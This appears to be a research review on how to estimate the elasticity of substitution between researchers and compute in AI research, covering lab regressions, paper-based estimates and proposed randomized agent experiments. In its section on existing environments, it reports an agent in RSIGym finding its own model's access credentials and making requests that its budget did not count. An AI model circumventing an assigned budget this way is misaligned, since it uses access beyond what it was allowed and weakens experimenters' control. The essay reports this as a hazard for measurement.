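The first-stage F statistic measures an instrument's strength, and the traditional threshold of 10 is too low to prevent this. Lee, McCrary and colleagues (2020), in *Valid t-ratio Inference for IV*, calculated that the usual 95% interval of 1.96 standard errors either side is fully reliable only if F exceeds 104.7. In 57 papers from a leading economics journal, about half of the results that had passed the conventional tests lost statistical significance under this threshold.

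The frontier-experiments regression has an F of 9.9. Lee and colleagues also provide multipliers for the standard error that grow as F falls, and the multiplier for this regression is about 3.46. The instrumented estimate is 0.13 with a standard error of 0.38, so the larger multiplier widens its interval from between −0.6 and 0.9 to between −1.2 and 1.5, which includes both complements and substitutes. The total-compute regression has an F of 125, which passes the stricter threshold. Its interval is 1.8 to 3.8, using a multiplier of 3.18 to account for the small number of labs.

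These corrections assume that the standard errors are reliable, and four labs are too few to ensure this. F is the square of the ratio of the instrument's estimated effect to its standard error. If the true standard error is 1.4 times the estimate, as the leave-one-out calculation suggested for the main regression, F is halved. The total-compute regression would then fall below the 104.7 threshold, and the frontier-experiments regression would have an F of about 5 and need a multiplier of about 7.

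The Anderson–Rubin test remains valid when an instrument is weak. It takes a proposed value of σ, subtracts the implied effect of prices from compute per employee, and checks whether local wages still predict the remainder. If they do, it rejects that σ. This would be a better way to report the instrumented results, but it still needs a reliable standard error. MacKinnon and colleagues decline to recommend any method for instruments in clustered data, because neither the theory nor the simulations are good enough.

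### The labs that are missing

All four labs in the sample became prominent. Labs that ran out of money, gave up or never produced a notable model are absent, as are some large successful ones, such as Meta's. Adding more successful labs would reduce the uncertainty but would not remove the bias from observing only successes.

This bias depends on whether labs' success was related to changes in their compute per employee, since a lab constant absorbs any permanent preference for compute. Labs that bet heavily on larger models did well over the sample period. If some labs expanded compute for reasons unrelated to prices, and this expansion helped them survive, the surviving labs will show a larger increase in compute per employee than prices alone would have caused. That biases the total-compute estimate toward substitution.

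Suppose the true σ is 0.8 at every lab, but chance and differences in strategy give the labs' individual slopes a standard deviation of 0.8. If only the quarter with the highest slopes survives, their average slope is about 1.8, so labor and compute look like substitutes when they are actually complements. The bias would go the other way if the survivors were labs that had saved money by limiting their compute.

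Forecasters may care mainly about σ at successful labs, since those are the ones likely to automate research. In that case, if σ differs between labs, it would be appropriate to sample only the successful ones. But the estimate would still be wrong if these labs' high compute per employee came from lucky bets rather than from their response to prices.

### Choosing which estimate to believe

Standard errors also leave out uncertainty about the specification. The two main estimates differ by 2.7, about eight times the clustered standard error of the total-compute estimate. Changing the sample and the compute price produces total-compute estimates from 0.89 to 2.64. A researcher could support almost any view about compute bottlenecks by choosing which of these estimates to report.

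Whitfill and Wu reduced this problem by publishing both specifications and several checks, but readers still can't see everything they tried. They mention checks that use only data from after 2022 or that calculate wages or research compute differently, but they don't report those estimates separately in the appendix. The sample from 2022 onward would have only about 11 observations, from which the regression would have to estimate σ and four lab constants.

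Choosing which results to report can cause bias even if each researcher is honest. σ cannot be negative, so a researcher who gets a negative estimate may reasonably suspect a mistake and try another specification. An estimate that is too high by the same amount may look plausible and be reported without further checks. If the true σ is 0.3 and the standard error is 0.42, about 24% of estimates will be negative, and discarding them raises the average of the rest to about 0.47. The bias is larger in small samples because they produce more negative estimates. Whitfill and Wu helped to avoid it by publishing their estimate of −0.10.

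Research on capital and labor suggests that such selection can have a large effect. In a 2022 meta-analysis, Sebastian Gechert and three co-authors examined 3,186 estimates of σ from 121 studies. The average estimate was 0.9, but it fell to 0.3 after they corrected for publication bias and two choices of method. Publication bias accounted for at least half of the fall. AI research has too few estimates to measure publication bias, but the same preference for plausible results would push published values up.

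### When a small sample also causes bias

Small samples mainly add variance, but they can also add bias, as when an instrument is weak. By chance, the instrument will be somewhat correlated with the influences it is supposed to exclude, which pulls the estimate toward the ordinary regression slope. That slope is −0.10 for frontier experiments, so if the true σ is higher, the estimate is biased toward complementarity.

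Controlling for slow adjustment can create another bias. A researcher might add the previous year's compute-to-labor ratio to the regression to separate a lab's immediate response to prices from its eventual one. In short records, lab constants make this ratio look less persistent than it is, as the economist Stephen Nickell showed in 1981. With 11 years of data, a true persistence of 0.5 would be estimated at about 0.35. If the immediate response is 0.4, the eventual response is 0.4/(1 − 0.5) = 0.8, but the researcher would calculate 0.4/(1 − 0.35) = 0.62. This biases the result toward complementarity, and the bias is much larger for a lab with only four years of data.

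### How much data would be enough

To see how far the present data fall short, suppose σ is either 0.7 or 1.3, and a researcher wants a 95% interval that excludes the wrong value at least 80% of the time. If we treat the current sample as two fully informative labs, each with about a decade of data, the clustered error implies a standard error of 0.48 for a single lab, and the Monte Carlo error implies 0.93. The table shows how many equally informative, independent labs the total-compute regression would need.

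| Goal | Using the clustered error | Using the Monte Carlo error |
|---|---|---|
| Tell 0.7 from 1.3 | 8 labs | 21 labs |
| Tell 0.7 or 1.3 from exactly 1 | 23 labs | 78 labs |

Few other frontier labs have existed for a decade, and those that have are not independent observations, because they buy similar chips and compete for the same researchers. Shared shocks would raise the numbers for all four labs.

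Distinguishing an elasticity of substitution of 0.7 from one of 1.3 with data from the same four labs would take about 20 to 30 years of data in total if each year's errors were independent and the price trend continued. If the effects of each year's shocks were permanent, it would take about 60 to 230 years. Quarterly or monthly records would add many observations but no labs, and data from neighboring months would be even more strongly correlated than data from neighboring years.

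These calculations cover only chance errors, and more data of the same kind would not remove the biases. Data from many small teams that face different prices for separate, known reasons would therefore be more useful than a longer history of the largest labs.

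## Estimates from research output

Published papers suit the output-based method because they cover many more research teams than there are frontier labs, and they report results as well as inputs. Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022) made an early estimate of this kind in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*. They studied computer-vision models and concluded that σ is very close to 1, but their evidence for that value is weaker than one might expect from the number of papers.

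### Computer-vision papers as observations

Besiroglu and colleagues collected 151 deep-learning models from publications of 2012 to 2021, covering two standard tests, ImageNet and COCO. ImageNet requires a model to classify a picture as one of 1,000 kinds of object, while COCO requires it to find and label the objects in a scene. The main regression uses 136 of the models, 96 for ImageNet and 40 for COCO.

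They measured a paper's output as its improvement over the models that other papers of the time used as baselines. If P is the new model's accuracy and B the median accuracy of the baselines, output is

ln(P/(1 − P)) − ln(B/(1 − B))

Going from 80% to 85% accuracy counts as 0.35, and going from 90% to 95% counts as 0.75, because the second step halves the remaining errors.

They measured compute as the number of operations in each model's final training run, estimated either from the model's design or from the chips and time used. To measure the team's skill, they trained a neural network on 49,251 machine-learning papers to predict citations and the standing of the journal or conference. The network's inputs included the authors' earlier publications and citations and their institutions' grants. The network compressed all its inputs into a single number, which they used as the measure of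 human capital. On papers held back from training, this measure accounted for over 55% of the variation in each outcome, four to five times as much as common measures such as the number of earlier citations.

The regression compares papers from the same year. In the pooled sample, 1% more compute is associated with 0.145% more output, and 1% more human capital with 0.278% more. If σ is 1, an efficient team with these coefficients would spend 34% of its budget on compute. The implied compute share ranges from 29% to 44% across all versions of the regression, whereas equipment usually accounts for less than 20% of spending in other American science and engineering research.

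### How tightly the data can pin down σ

To estimate σ, Besiroglu and colleagues added the squared term from Kmenta's approximation, which turns the equation into what economists call a translog function:

ln(output) = constant for the year + β_K ln K + β_L ln L + ½ρβ_Kβ_L(ln K − ln L)²

Here K is training compute, L is human capital and ρ is again (σ − 1)/σ. They repeated the estimation on 10,000 resampled data sets and plotted the results but did not list the values. They describe the estimates as "very tightly clustered around unity", and slightly above 1 for the tasks with the most data.

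The published results allow a rough check of how tight the clusters of estimates should be. The regressions' fit shows how widely papers scatter around their predicted output, and the standard errors show how much compute and human capital vary. Together, these give the range in which about 95% of estimates should fall if σ is exactly 1.

| Sample | Papers | Standard deviation of unexplained ln(output) | Expected range of σ estimates |
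|---|---|---|---|
| Both tasks | 136 | 0.53 | 0.8 to 1.4 |
| Image classification | 96 | 0.40 | 0.7 to 1.6 |
| Object detection | 40 | 0.71 | 0.4 to no upper limit |

The range for both tasks is fairly narrow and would rule out strong complements. But the description also covers the 40 object-detection papers, which should not produce a tight cluster. These ranges also account for β_K and β_L summing to only 0.42. The equation above is correct only if they sum to 1, and using it unchanged would make the expected ranges even wider.

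The choice of units could explain the discrepancy. Kmenta's approximation needs units in which a typical paper's ratio of K to L is about 1. The human-capital number has no natural unit, as Besiroglu and colleagues acknowledge, while a training run can take around 10¹⁸ operations. If they entered compute as a raw count of operations and kept β_K and β_L at their values from the main regression, ln K − ln L would be within a few units of 41 for every paper. Over that narrow range, its square is almost a linear function of ln K, and the main regression has already accounted for any linear relationship. The squared term would therefore explain almost nothing more, and the estimate would be very close to 1 whatever the true σ. The paper does not report how the variables were scaled or whether these coefficients were kept fixed, so the tight clusters are weak evidence until someone repeats the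 calculation.

### What papers gain over labs, and what they lose

Papers have advantages over the yearly records of four labs. Comparing papers from the same year removes the effects of falling chip prices and the field's general progress, which dominate the lab data. Compute also varies far more across papers, spanning four orders of magnitude among the image-classification models and two among the object-detection models.

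The papers are not all independent, because one company or university can contribute several. The standard errors allow the variance to differ between papers but assume that the papers are independent. Besiroglu and colleagues also left out three to five papers at a time to check whether outliers drove the main coefficients, but this would not reveal whether the coefficients depended on one large lab.

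A bigger problem is that the compute measure covers only a paper's final training run and omits the trial runs before it. This omission would be harmless if trial runs always used the same multiple of the final run's compute. Besiroglu and colleagues do not know whether larger projects use proportionally more compute on trial runs, and they expect variation in the multiple to make the return to compute look too small.

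Training compute also raises accuracy directly, since a team can usually get a better result by training a larger version of an existing design, without discovering anything. The coefficient on compute therefore combines the value of experiments with the value of a bigger final model. The bigger model probably accounts for most of it, because only the final run is in the data. The resulting σ describes how well skilled researchers can make up for a smaller final model, but forecasts of automated research depend on whether researchers can make up for running fewer experiments. The σ for that could be quite different.

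The sample also leaves out research that failed or went unpublished, and this selection can create curvature in the data. If journals and conferences accept only good results, papers that used little compute appear only when their authors were lucky or had an unusually good idea, while papers that used a lot of compute appear more regularly. The relationship between compute and output then looks flat at the low end and steep at the high end, as it would if compute and labor were substitutes. With the pooled coefficients and scatter, publishing only the better half of results would turn a true σ of 1 into an estimate of about 1.3.

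Besiroglu and colleagues discuss a related problem, which is that authors may be more likely to report their compute when they used a lot of it or got leading results. This would make compute look more productive than it is. Besiroglu and colleagues expect the bias to be small, partly because leading conferences encourage all authors to report compute. They do not discuss simultaneity or use an instrumental variable.

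### Random errors in output and in the inputs

Random errors in measured output do not bias the estimate of σ, but they make it less precise. The scatter of 0.53 in the pooled regression means that a typical paper's output differs from its predicted value by a factor of about 1.7. If σ is 0.5, a team with ten times the usual compute for its human capital produces about 16% less than the Cobb–Douglas function predicts. This difference is small relative to the scatter, so a single paper gives almost no information about σ, and detecting the difference requires a large number of papers.

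Precision also depends heavily on how much the mix of inputs varies. Because the term is the square of ln(K/L), halving the spread in ln(K/L) quarters the term's variation, and matching the original precision takes 16 times as many observations. In the pooled sample, a typical paper's ratio of compute to human capital differs from the average by a factor of about eight. If labs typically differed by a factor of two, estimating σ as precisely as 136 papers could would require roughly 12,000 independent observations.

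A wide spread also biases estimates from Kmenta's approximation toward 1. With as much spread as in these papers, the approximation would give 0.6 for a true σ of 0.5 and 1.7 for a true σ of 2, even with perfect data.

Random errors in the inputs pull the estimate of σ toward 1, by an amount that depends on a, the share of the variation in recorded ln K that is real. The errors multiply the slope on ln K by a and the curvature by about a². Converting the coefficients into σ offsets part of this shrinkage because it divides the curvature by the slopes. The table uses the pooled coefficients and assumes that human capital varies little and is measured without error.

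| Share of recorded variation in compute that is real | Estimate if σ = 0.5 | Estimate if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.50 | 2.0 |
| 80% | 0.57 | 1.6 |
| 50% | 0.71 | 1.3 |

Poor input data would therefore produce an estimate near 1 whatever the true value, whereas random errors in prices always push a price-based estimate down. Besiroglu and colleagues argue that errors in compute matter little when compute spans orders of magnitude. This is reasonable for the operation counts but less convincing for human capital, which varies much less and which they infer from citations and journal rankings.

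### Benchmarks with a ceiling, and patents

Estimates of σ are biased when errors in measuring output depend on the inputs. Many benchmarks have a maximum score, and models that approach it seem to stop improving. Douglas and Verstyuk (2025) point out in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* that models already achieve perfect scores on MNIST, a test of reading handwritten digits. If the models with the most compute reach the maximum first, extra compute seems to achieve less and less. In an output-based regression, this looks like a shortage of labor, so the estimate of σ is too low.

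The formula Besiroglu and colleagues use reduces this problem by giving more weight to gains near 100%, but it assumes that 100% is attainable. If mislabeled test images cap attainable accuracy at 95%, the formula captures 86% of the true gain from 70% to 75% accuracy, but only 62% of the true gain from 85% to 90%. Comparing models from the same year does not remove this error if that year's compute-heavy models are closest to the cap.

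Douglas and Verstyuk tried to avoid benchmark ceilings by building an index from 8,858 combinations of tasks and data sets. The index grows both when models improve and when researchers introduce new benchmarks, and it doubles about every two and a half to three years. They also tracked the numbers of AI papers and patents, which doubled about every ten years over the full period. Measured progress is therefore between about 7% and 32% a year, depending on which output is counted.

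They assumed a Cobb–Douglas function, in which σ is 1, instead of estimating σ, because several decades of annual data are a small sample. They set compute's weight at 0.20 using American data on how research firms divide their income. The function fits the different series reasonably well. This fit is weak evidence about σ, because steadily growing inputs can match a steadily growing output at many values of σ.

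Patents have been more useful in research on the economy as a whole. In *R&D Capital and the Idea Production Function*, Growiec, McAdam and Mućk (2023) measured output by American patent applications from 1968 to 2019 and estimated a σ of 0.7 to 0.8 between research capital and research labor. That makes the two complements, but there is no strong reason to expect the same value for computing power in AI research. Patent counts also respond to changes in patent law that are unrelated to the amount of research done.

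Secrecy at AI labs is a further problem. Besiroglu and colleagues thought that companies were relatively open about their AI research in the years they studied, but frontier labs now keep many of their methods secret. If the labs with the most compute are also the most secretive, counts of papers or published methods understate their output, and the estimate of σ is again too low. A measure based on released models would capture secret methods, but only once a lab has put them into a product.

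### Ideas from outside the lab

A lab's progress also depends on other people's work. The Transformer, the design behind most language models, uses residual connections, a technique developed by computer-vision researchers. A regression for language models that counts only language researchers credits them with the vision researchers' work. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024), a survey of methods for measuring the returns to research, describes the choice between narrow and broad measures of research input as a basic and largely unsolved problem. The choice matters a great deal in a new field, because narrow measures start from a low base and can grow much faster than broad ones.

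Suppose a lab's own staff grows from 100 to 1,000, while ideas from outside contribute as much as another 900 researchers throughout. Recorded labor rises tenfold, but the labor behind the lab's progress rises only from 1,000 to 1,900. If compute grows faster than staff, the true ratio of compute to labor rises by more than the records show. The regression then attributes the effects of a large change in the ratio to a smaller one, which exaggerates both complementarity and substitutability. If the missing contribution is mostly compute, for example from experiments at other labs, the regression can instead understate either one.

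A constant for each year controls for ideas that help every lab equally, but not for the advantage of a lab that has enough compute to test hundreds of published ideas and keep the few that work at large scale. That lab's compute will look more productive because of research it did not fund. Adding all academic research to the inputs would not solve the problem, because much of it has no bearing on frontier models and nobody has good figures for the compute that universities used.

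### Disagreement over the rate of algorithmic progress

The natural measure of output for AI research is the growth of algorithmic efficiency, or how much less compute a lab needs each year to reach the same capability. Cunningham and colleagues surveyed published estimates and found that they differ widely. In 2024, Ho and co-authors found a threefold gain per year for pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training a language model. For the whole training process, Whitfill and co-authors estimated a 3.5-fold gain per year in 2025, and Ho estimated a tenfold gain in 2026. Cunningham and colleagues add that estimates of training compute for models since 2024 are uncertain, so the most recent progress is among the hardest to measure.

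This disagreement also affects the price-based estimates. Progress of tenfold a year would lower the adjusted total-compute estimate from 1.55 to about 1.3.

In the output-based method, an error in the measured rate of progress is more serious if it varies with compute. If every lab's true rate is twice the recorded one, the error changes only the constant, not the estimate of σ. But Gundlach and co-authors have evidence of an error that does vary with compute. They estimate, according to Cunningham and colleagues, that pretraining efficiency improved 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at frontier scale. In logarithms, the frontier rate is 2.3 times the small-scale rate.

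Two labs with equally good researchers can record very different progress because one trains larger models. Part of this difference is real, since some innovations save a larger share of compute in larger models. If the advantage of larger models rises steadily with the logarithm of compute, the regression overstates compute's weight, which also distorts the σ calculated from the curvature. If it appears mainly near the frontier, output curves upward as compute increases, and compute and labor look like substitutes. Measuring every lab's methods at one common scale would remove the difference caused by scale, but the choice of scale would favor some methods over others.

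Researchers often know only an average rate of progress over several years. Cunningham and colleagues report that the compute needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, on its original training objective fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. This averages about 2.5-fold a year but does not show which years were fast. A researcher who fills in the years by assuming constant progress effectively chooses σ. If compute and labor also grow at constant rates, their logarithms follow straight lines, while the squared gap between those logarithms follows a curve. A constant rate of progress then fits only if the coefficient on the squared term is zero, which makes the estimated σ 1. The assumption removes any slowdown or acceleration that would have shown whether labor and compute are complements or substitutes.

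Erdil and colleagues show that one average rate of progress provides little information even about a simpler model with a single research input. They used the finding that efficiency in computer vision doubled every nine months from 2012 to 2022, together with the number of people publishing in the field. Their model has one exponent, λ, for how progress responds to research input and another for how quickly ideas become harder to find. Starting from deliberately vague assumptions, they obtained a 90% range for λ of 0.29 to 6.0. A model with two inputs would also require estimates of σ and the weight on compute.

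### A chess program with good data

Stockfish, an open-source chess program, avoids many of these problems. Its developers have released frequent updates and tested them against earlier versions, so Erdil and colleagues had 255 measurements of its strength from 2013 to 2024. Doubling the program's speed is known to raise its rating by about 99 points, and they used this relationship to convert the ratings into efficiency. For research input they used the number of tests completed each day on Fishtest, the project's shared testing platform.

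The estimated λ was 0.39 (standard error 0.08), which means that 10% more testing went with about 4% faster progress at a given level of efficiency. A model without testing fitted significantly worse (p = 0.004), and the last fifth of the data was about 16 times as likely under the model's prediction with testing as under the one without it. Erdil and colleagues still considered the evidence weaker than they would like and thought that additional controls might overturn it.

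They had much less success with the productivity of the American economy, although they had 67 years of data. Research input and productivity had grown together so closely that their correlation was 0.974. As a rule of thumb, a correlation of c between two explanatory variables multiplies the effective sample size for separating their effects by 1 − c², so the 67 years were equivalent to about three observations. If compute and labor at AI labs were equally correlated, Whitfill and Wu's 27 lab-years would be equivalent to fewer than two observations for separating the effects of the two inputs on research output.

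Stockfish cannot be used to estimate σ, because the number of tests is a single input that combines labor and compute. Each test requires both a developer's idea and a computer to run it. Estimating σ would require separate records of developers' time and computing power, with enough independent variation in each.

Good records did not solve the problem of endogeneity either, since people may run more tests when chess programming looks promising. In 2020 Stockfish's developers introduced a small neural network to evaluate positions, and the program's efficiency jumped. If the prospect of such a jump attracts contributors, the regression overstates the effect of their tests by including progress that would have happened anyway. If people instead work harder when progress has stalled, the regression understates the effect. Erdil and colleagues therefore looked for an instrument for the amount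 of testing. They found none that had enough data and required a clearly more plausible assumption than the assumption that the amount of testing is unrelated to the program's prospects.

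## Randomized experiments and surveys as alternatives

Erdil and colleagues found no suitable instrument for the amount of testing on Stockfish, but a lab could create one by randomly assigning more people to some teams and more chips to others. A team's unmeasured prospects would then be unrelated to its inputs, apart from chance. Teams working at the same time would also face the same chip prices and have access to the same published algorithms, so trends in either could not be mistaken for substitution.

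Random assignment doesn't solve the problem of small samples or make research output easier to measure. An experiment's results also apply only to the kind of research studied.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving teams randomized amounts of labor and experimental compute, though they note this would be expensive. A simpler proposal from 2025 was to randomize only compute budgets and compare how much software innovation different researchers achieve. That would measure the return to compute, but σ depends on how this return changes with a team's labor, so both inputs have to vary.

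### A two-by-two example

Suppose a lab divides its teams at random into four groups and measures each group's average research output. The table gives invented results for three values of σ, with constant returns to scale and a weight of 0.6 on compute.

| Group | Output if σ = 0.5 | Output if σ = 1 | Output if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual labor and compute | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Twice the labor | 125 | 132 | 136 |
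| Twice the compute | 143 | 152 | 156 |
| Twice both | 200 | 200 | 200 |

σ is below 1 if doubling both inputs raises output by more than the product of the gains from doubling each one alone. In the first column, that product is 1.25 × 1.43 = 1.79, while doubling both inputs doubles output. Each input is worth more when the other is also plentiful, so they are complements. If the joint gain equals the product, σ is 1, and if it is smaller, σ is above 1 and the inputs are substitutes.

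To calculate σ itself, write a, b and c for the outputs of the last three groups divided by that of the first. Doubling both inputs reveals the returns to scale, ν, because c = 2^ν. Then define A = a^(1/ν) and B = b^(1/ν), which removes the effect of scale from the separate gains. The CES function implies

A^ρ + B^ρ = 1 + 2^ρ, where σ = 1/(1 − ρ)

The weight γ drops out of the equation. It always holds at ρ = 0, so the estimate comes from the other solution. In the first column, where ν is 1, this solution is ρ = −1, since 0.8 + 0.7 = 1 + 0.5. This gives σ = 0.5.

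Real output is noisy. The test of σ = 1 is whether ln c − ln a − ln b differs from zero, and this quantity is only 0.11 in the first column. Its standard error is 2s/√n, where n is the number of teams in each group and s is the standard deviation of the logarithm of output. The next table gives the total number of teams needed for an 80% chance of rejecting σ = 1 at the 5% level. An s of 0.5 is close to the 0.53 among computer-vision papers, while 0.2 would require much more predictable research.

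| Increase in each input | True σ = 0.5, scatter 0.5 | True σ = 2, scatter 0.5 | True σ = 0.5, scatter 0.2 | True σ = 2, scatter 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 2,450 | 9,530 | 390 | 1,530 |
| 4-fold | 170 | 610 | 30 | 100 |
| 10-fold | 30 | 90 | 10 | 20 |

Doubling is therefore a poor choice of treatment. Larger changes make σ much easier to detect and are closer to what automation might bring, but no lab can make a team ten times larger for a few weeks and expect it to work normally.

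Having many teams attempt the same few tasks would reduce the scatter, but the result would apply more narrowly. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared 24 human experts and 20 AI models as designers of experiments on eight small research tasks. A model's efficiency relative to the experts often differed by orders of magnitude between tasks, and this variation was the main source of uncertainty. If σ varies as much, a thousand runs on eight tasks would give precise estimates for those tasks but little information about σ on any other task.

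### Small tasks, copying and short trials

Small tasks cannot show whether experiments need more compute as frontier models grow. Whitfill and Wu's two specifications differ on this point. Every task in *TasteVal*, for example, runs on a single H100 chip. The tasks also have a fast, reliable score, which frontier research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of two models fell by about half, but with so few tasks the drop was not statistically significant.

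An experiment could address the disagreement by randomizing a third factor, the size of the model on which a team's method is finally tested. Under the frontier-experiments specification, doubling that size has the same effect as halving the team's compute. If researchers can extrapolate well from small models, the effect of doubling it is much smaller. The final tests would be costly, and only a few companies could run them at the frontier.

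Copying between teams is a separate problem because it makes a team's output depend on other teams' inputs. In *ENPIRE* (2026), a system in which AI agents improve the control software of robots, the agents spontaneously copied and merged one another's successful training recipes. *AReaL-RSI* (2026) gives some idea of how much sharing can matter. Agents that shared their experience and had specialized roles produced chip code that ran with 1.9% to 27.5% less delay than code from agents working independently.

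The direction of the bias depends on which teams copy. Suppose the true σ is 0.5, as in the first column of the example. If the teams with the usual inputs copy enough to raise their output from 100 to 110, the estimate falls to 0.3. If instead the teams with extra labor have time to study other teams' work and raise their output from 125 to 140, the estimate rises to 1. A lab can prevent copying by isolating the teams, but isolated teams are less like a real lab, where researchers constantly share results.

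Short trials probably bias the estimate toward complementarity. A team that unexpectedly receives more chips may just run its existing queue of experiments faster, while with a year's notice it would choose different projects. Extra researchers also need time to find ways of working that use less compute. Short trials therefore understate the gain from doubling either input alone relative to the gain from doubling both, which lets the team carry on as before at twice the size. In a month-long trial, even teams whose inputs are substitutes in the long run could produce results like those in the first column. Announcing the budgets before teams plan their work would reduce the problem.

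### Using AI agents as the labor

Cunningham and colleagues suggest AI labor as a cheaper alternative to human labor. In *TasteVal*, an attempt by a human expert cost $9,123 on average, including salary, chips and the AI agents that ran the experiments. An attempt by the best model, Opus 5.5, cost $282. At those prices, a design with fourfold changes and 170 teams would cost about $3.9 million with people and $120,000 with agents.

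Agents are also easier to control. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) gives each agent one A100 chip for 10 hours and a separate allowance of 5 million tokens, with output tokens counting more than input tokens. An experimenter could vary the two limits independently, although the time limit restricts thinking as well as computing. *ComputeWise* (Pakhomov, Pakhomova and colleagues, 2026) replaces the chip with a simulation that replays recorded runs to the agent's code, which made it possible to run hundreds of experiments without a real GPU.

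The value of σ for agents may differ from its value for people. Pakhomov and colleagues found that unaided agents spent only 52% of their GPU time on work needed for the answer and 22% on unnecessary work, while the chips sat idle for the other 26%. Better software around the agents removed over 80% of the extra time they took to reach the answer. A constant rate of waste would not affect σ, since it reduces effective compute by the same factor in every group. But if agents with more chips leave more of them idle, extra compute looks less useful than it would be to a better-organized team.

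People and agents also design experiments differently. In *TasteVal*, the strongest human experts first measured how much results varied between identical runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. The model Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed, and it bundled several training runs into one experiment, whereas people usually changed one thing at a time. The same chip-hour therefore yields different information depending on who plans the experiments.

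It is also unclear what doubling AI labor means, since an experimenter can run twice as many agents, let one agent think for twice as long, or use a better model. *AutoScientists* (Gao, Fang and Zitnik, 2026) varied the number of agents in a team. On a language-model training task, teams of two, four and nine reached practically the same result, and a team of fourteen did worse by about six times the usual variation between runs. On a protein task, the correlation between predictions and measurements fell from 0.87 with two agents to 0.51 with fourteen. These were mostly single runs, but if larger teams do lower output, a CES function cannot represent the effect. Letting one agent think for longer avoids the problem of coordinating a team, so it may be a better treatment than adding agents.

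### Existing environments with controlled budgets

No published experiment seems to have randomized labor and experimental compute separately, with people or with agents. Several recent studies control research budgets closely enough to show what such an experiment would require.

In *RSIGym*, Meng, Du and colleagues (2026) had six AI research agents try to improve a smaller language model on five benchmarks. Each run had a budget of $500 for training, running the smaller model and buying output from other models. They repeated four runs, with two of the agents on two benchmarks, at $1,000. Three of the four scores rose, two of them by less than 3 percentage points. In the fourth run, Opus 5 spent $869 instead of $440 and scored 6 points lower.

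These results contain almost no information about σ. Each combination had one run, and none of the $1,000 runs used its whole budget, so doubling the budget did not double the compute. More importantly, *RSIGym* bills the research agent's own thinking outside the budget. Labor therefore had no limit, and the experiment varied it only by using different models. The budget also covers more than experimental compute, because an agent can spend it on another model's work.

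Agents can also get around an assigned budget. In one excluded run, Opus 5 found the access credentials for its own model and made 15 successful requests that the budget did not count before Meng and colleagues stopped the run. The requests cost only $0.06, but in a two-by-two experiment, more uncounted use would give some teams labor or compute meant for others.

METR's July 2026 work on the expenditure horizon compares AI agents and humans in dollars. The horizon is the budget at which an agent and a human achieve the same improvement. At smaller budgets, the agent is better value. METR measured the horizon on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on eight H100 chips.

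Interviews with two leading contributors and estimates by an AI judge implied that people need about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500, for each 1% gain in speed. METR then ran six AI models on the problem, spending up to $10,000 a run over five days. After METR rechecked the gains to remove lucky results, the models' horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. The best model, Opus 4.8, gained about 1.5%.

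METR's budget combines tokens and GPU time, so it does not vary labor and compute separately. Each agent had continuous access to 32 chips, and experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs. The human estimate leaves out compute because each of the two contributors spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on it across all their records. One of them told METR that the bottleneck was "ideas, not compute." The human and agent curves compare different workers using very different mixes of inputs, so the gap between the curves cannot be attributed to either difference.

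*AIRA_2* (2026) comes closer in form to a two-factor experiment. It fits performance as a function of the number of AI subagents and how long they run. However, both factors use compute as well as labor, so a lab with a fixed GPU budget has to choose between more subagents and more time. The formula also multiplies a term for subagents by a term for time, which fixes in advance part of the interaction that an experiment would need to measure.

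*TasteVal* has the most relevant variation. Every attempt has the same limit of 40 H100-hours for experiments, and the researcher's thinking does not count toward it. Jaffe and Sherburn ran one model, Opus 5.0, at four levels of thinking. At the highest level, the model had to keep thinking between experiments, up to a limit. It reached the same score with about 28% less experimental compute than at the level below, but at 53% higher total cost. The 95% interval for the difference in compute runs from 54% less to 16% more, so it is uncertain whether the highest level reduced compute at all.

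This comparison is one step along the curve of thinking and compute combinations that give the same result. σ describes how fast the rate of exchange between the two worsens along that curve, and with a CES function, three accurately measured points would be enough to estimate it. *TasteVal* also records scores throughout each attempt, so it has results for less than 40 hours. But an agent that expects 40 hours may plan differently from one that gets 10, so a proper test would assign the compute limits in advance.

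*TasteVal* runs experiments one after another on a single chip, so its compute is serial. More serial compute gives a researcher more rounds of learning, while a larger cluster only allows more experiments in each round. Labs mostly add compute by expanding their clusters, and labor could substitute better for one kind of compute than for the other.

### Three questions for managers

The cheapest proposal from Cunningham and colleagues is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both doubled. The three answers correspond to a, b and c in the two-by-two example, so the same equation gives σ.

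The third question, about doubling both inputs, matters as much as the first two. The forum commenter guessed that Anthropic would make 1.5 times the progress with twice the researchers and 1.18 times with twice the chips, but gave no figure for doubling both. If that figure were 2, σ would be 0.46; if it were 1.77, σ would be 1; and if it were 1.7, σ would be 2.2. Few managers could say confidently whether twice the people and chips would yield 1.7 or 2 times the progress, and averaging many answers helps only if their errors are unrelated.

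Mistakes may be related because managers reason from present budgets. Suppose a manager assumes that each input contributes in proportion to its share of spending. By Whitfill's figures, salaries were 41% of OpenAI's combined spending on salaries and research compute in 2024, so this manager would answer 1.33 for doubling researchers, 1.50 for doubling compute and 2 for doubling both. The first two answers multiply to 2, so the estimate of σ would be exactly 1 whatever its true value. Asking about tenfold changes, or about specific past projects, might make managers think about bottlenecks instead of budgets.

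No published survey appears to have asked all three questions. Finding people to answer them should be possible, since the technical workers whom METR (2026) surveyed about AI tools included 48 founders and managers. Earlier surveys asked about one input at a time:

- In *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), 51.2% of participants expected unlimited computing resources to at least double the rate of progress.
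- *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) asked how much progress the past decade would have lost if each of five inputs had been halved. Respondents thought slower falls in the cost of computing would have hurt most, and less researcher effort was among the inputs that mattered least. Suspiciously many answered 0% or 100%, which suggests that some misunderstood the question.
- Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues (2024), in *Resource Democratization*, asked more than 500 American AI researchers in 2022 what they would buy first if their project's budget doubled. About 52% chose more staff and a fifth chose compute.

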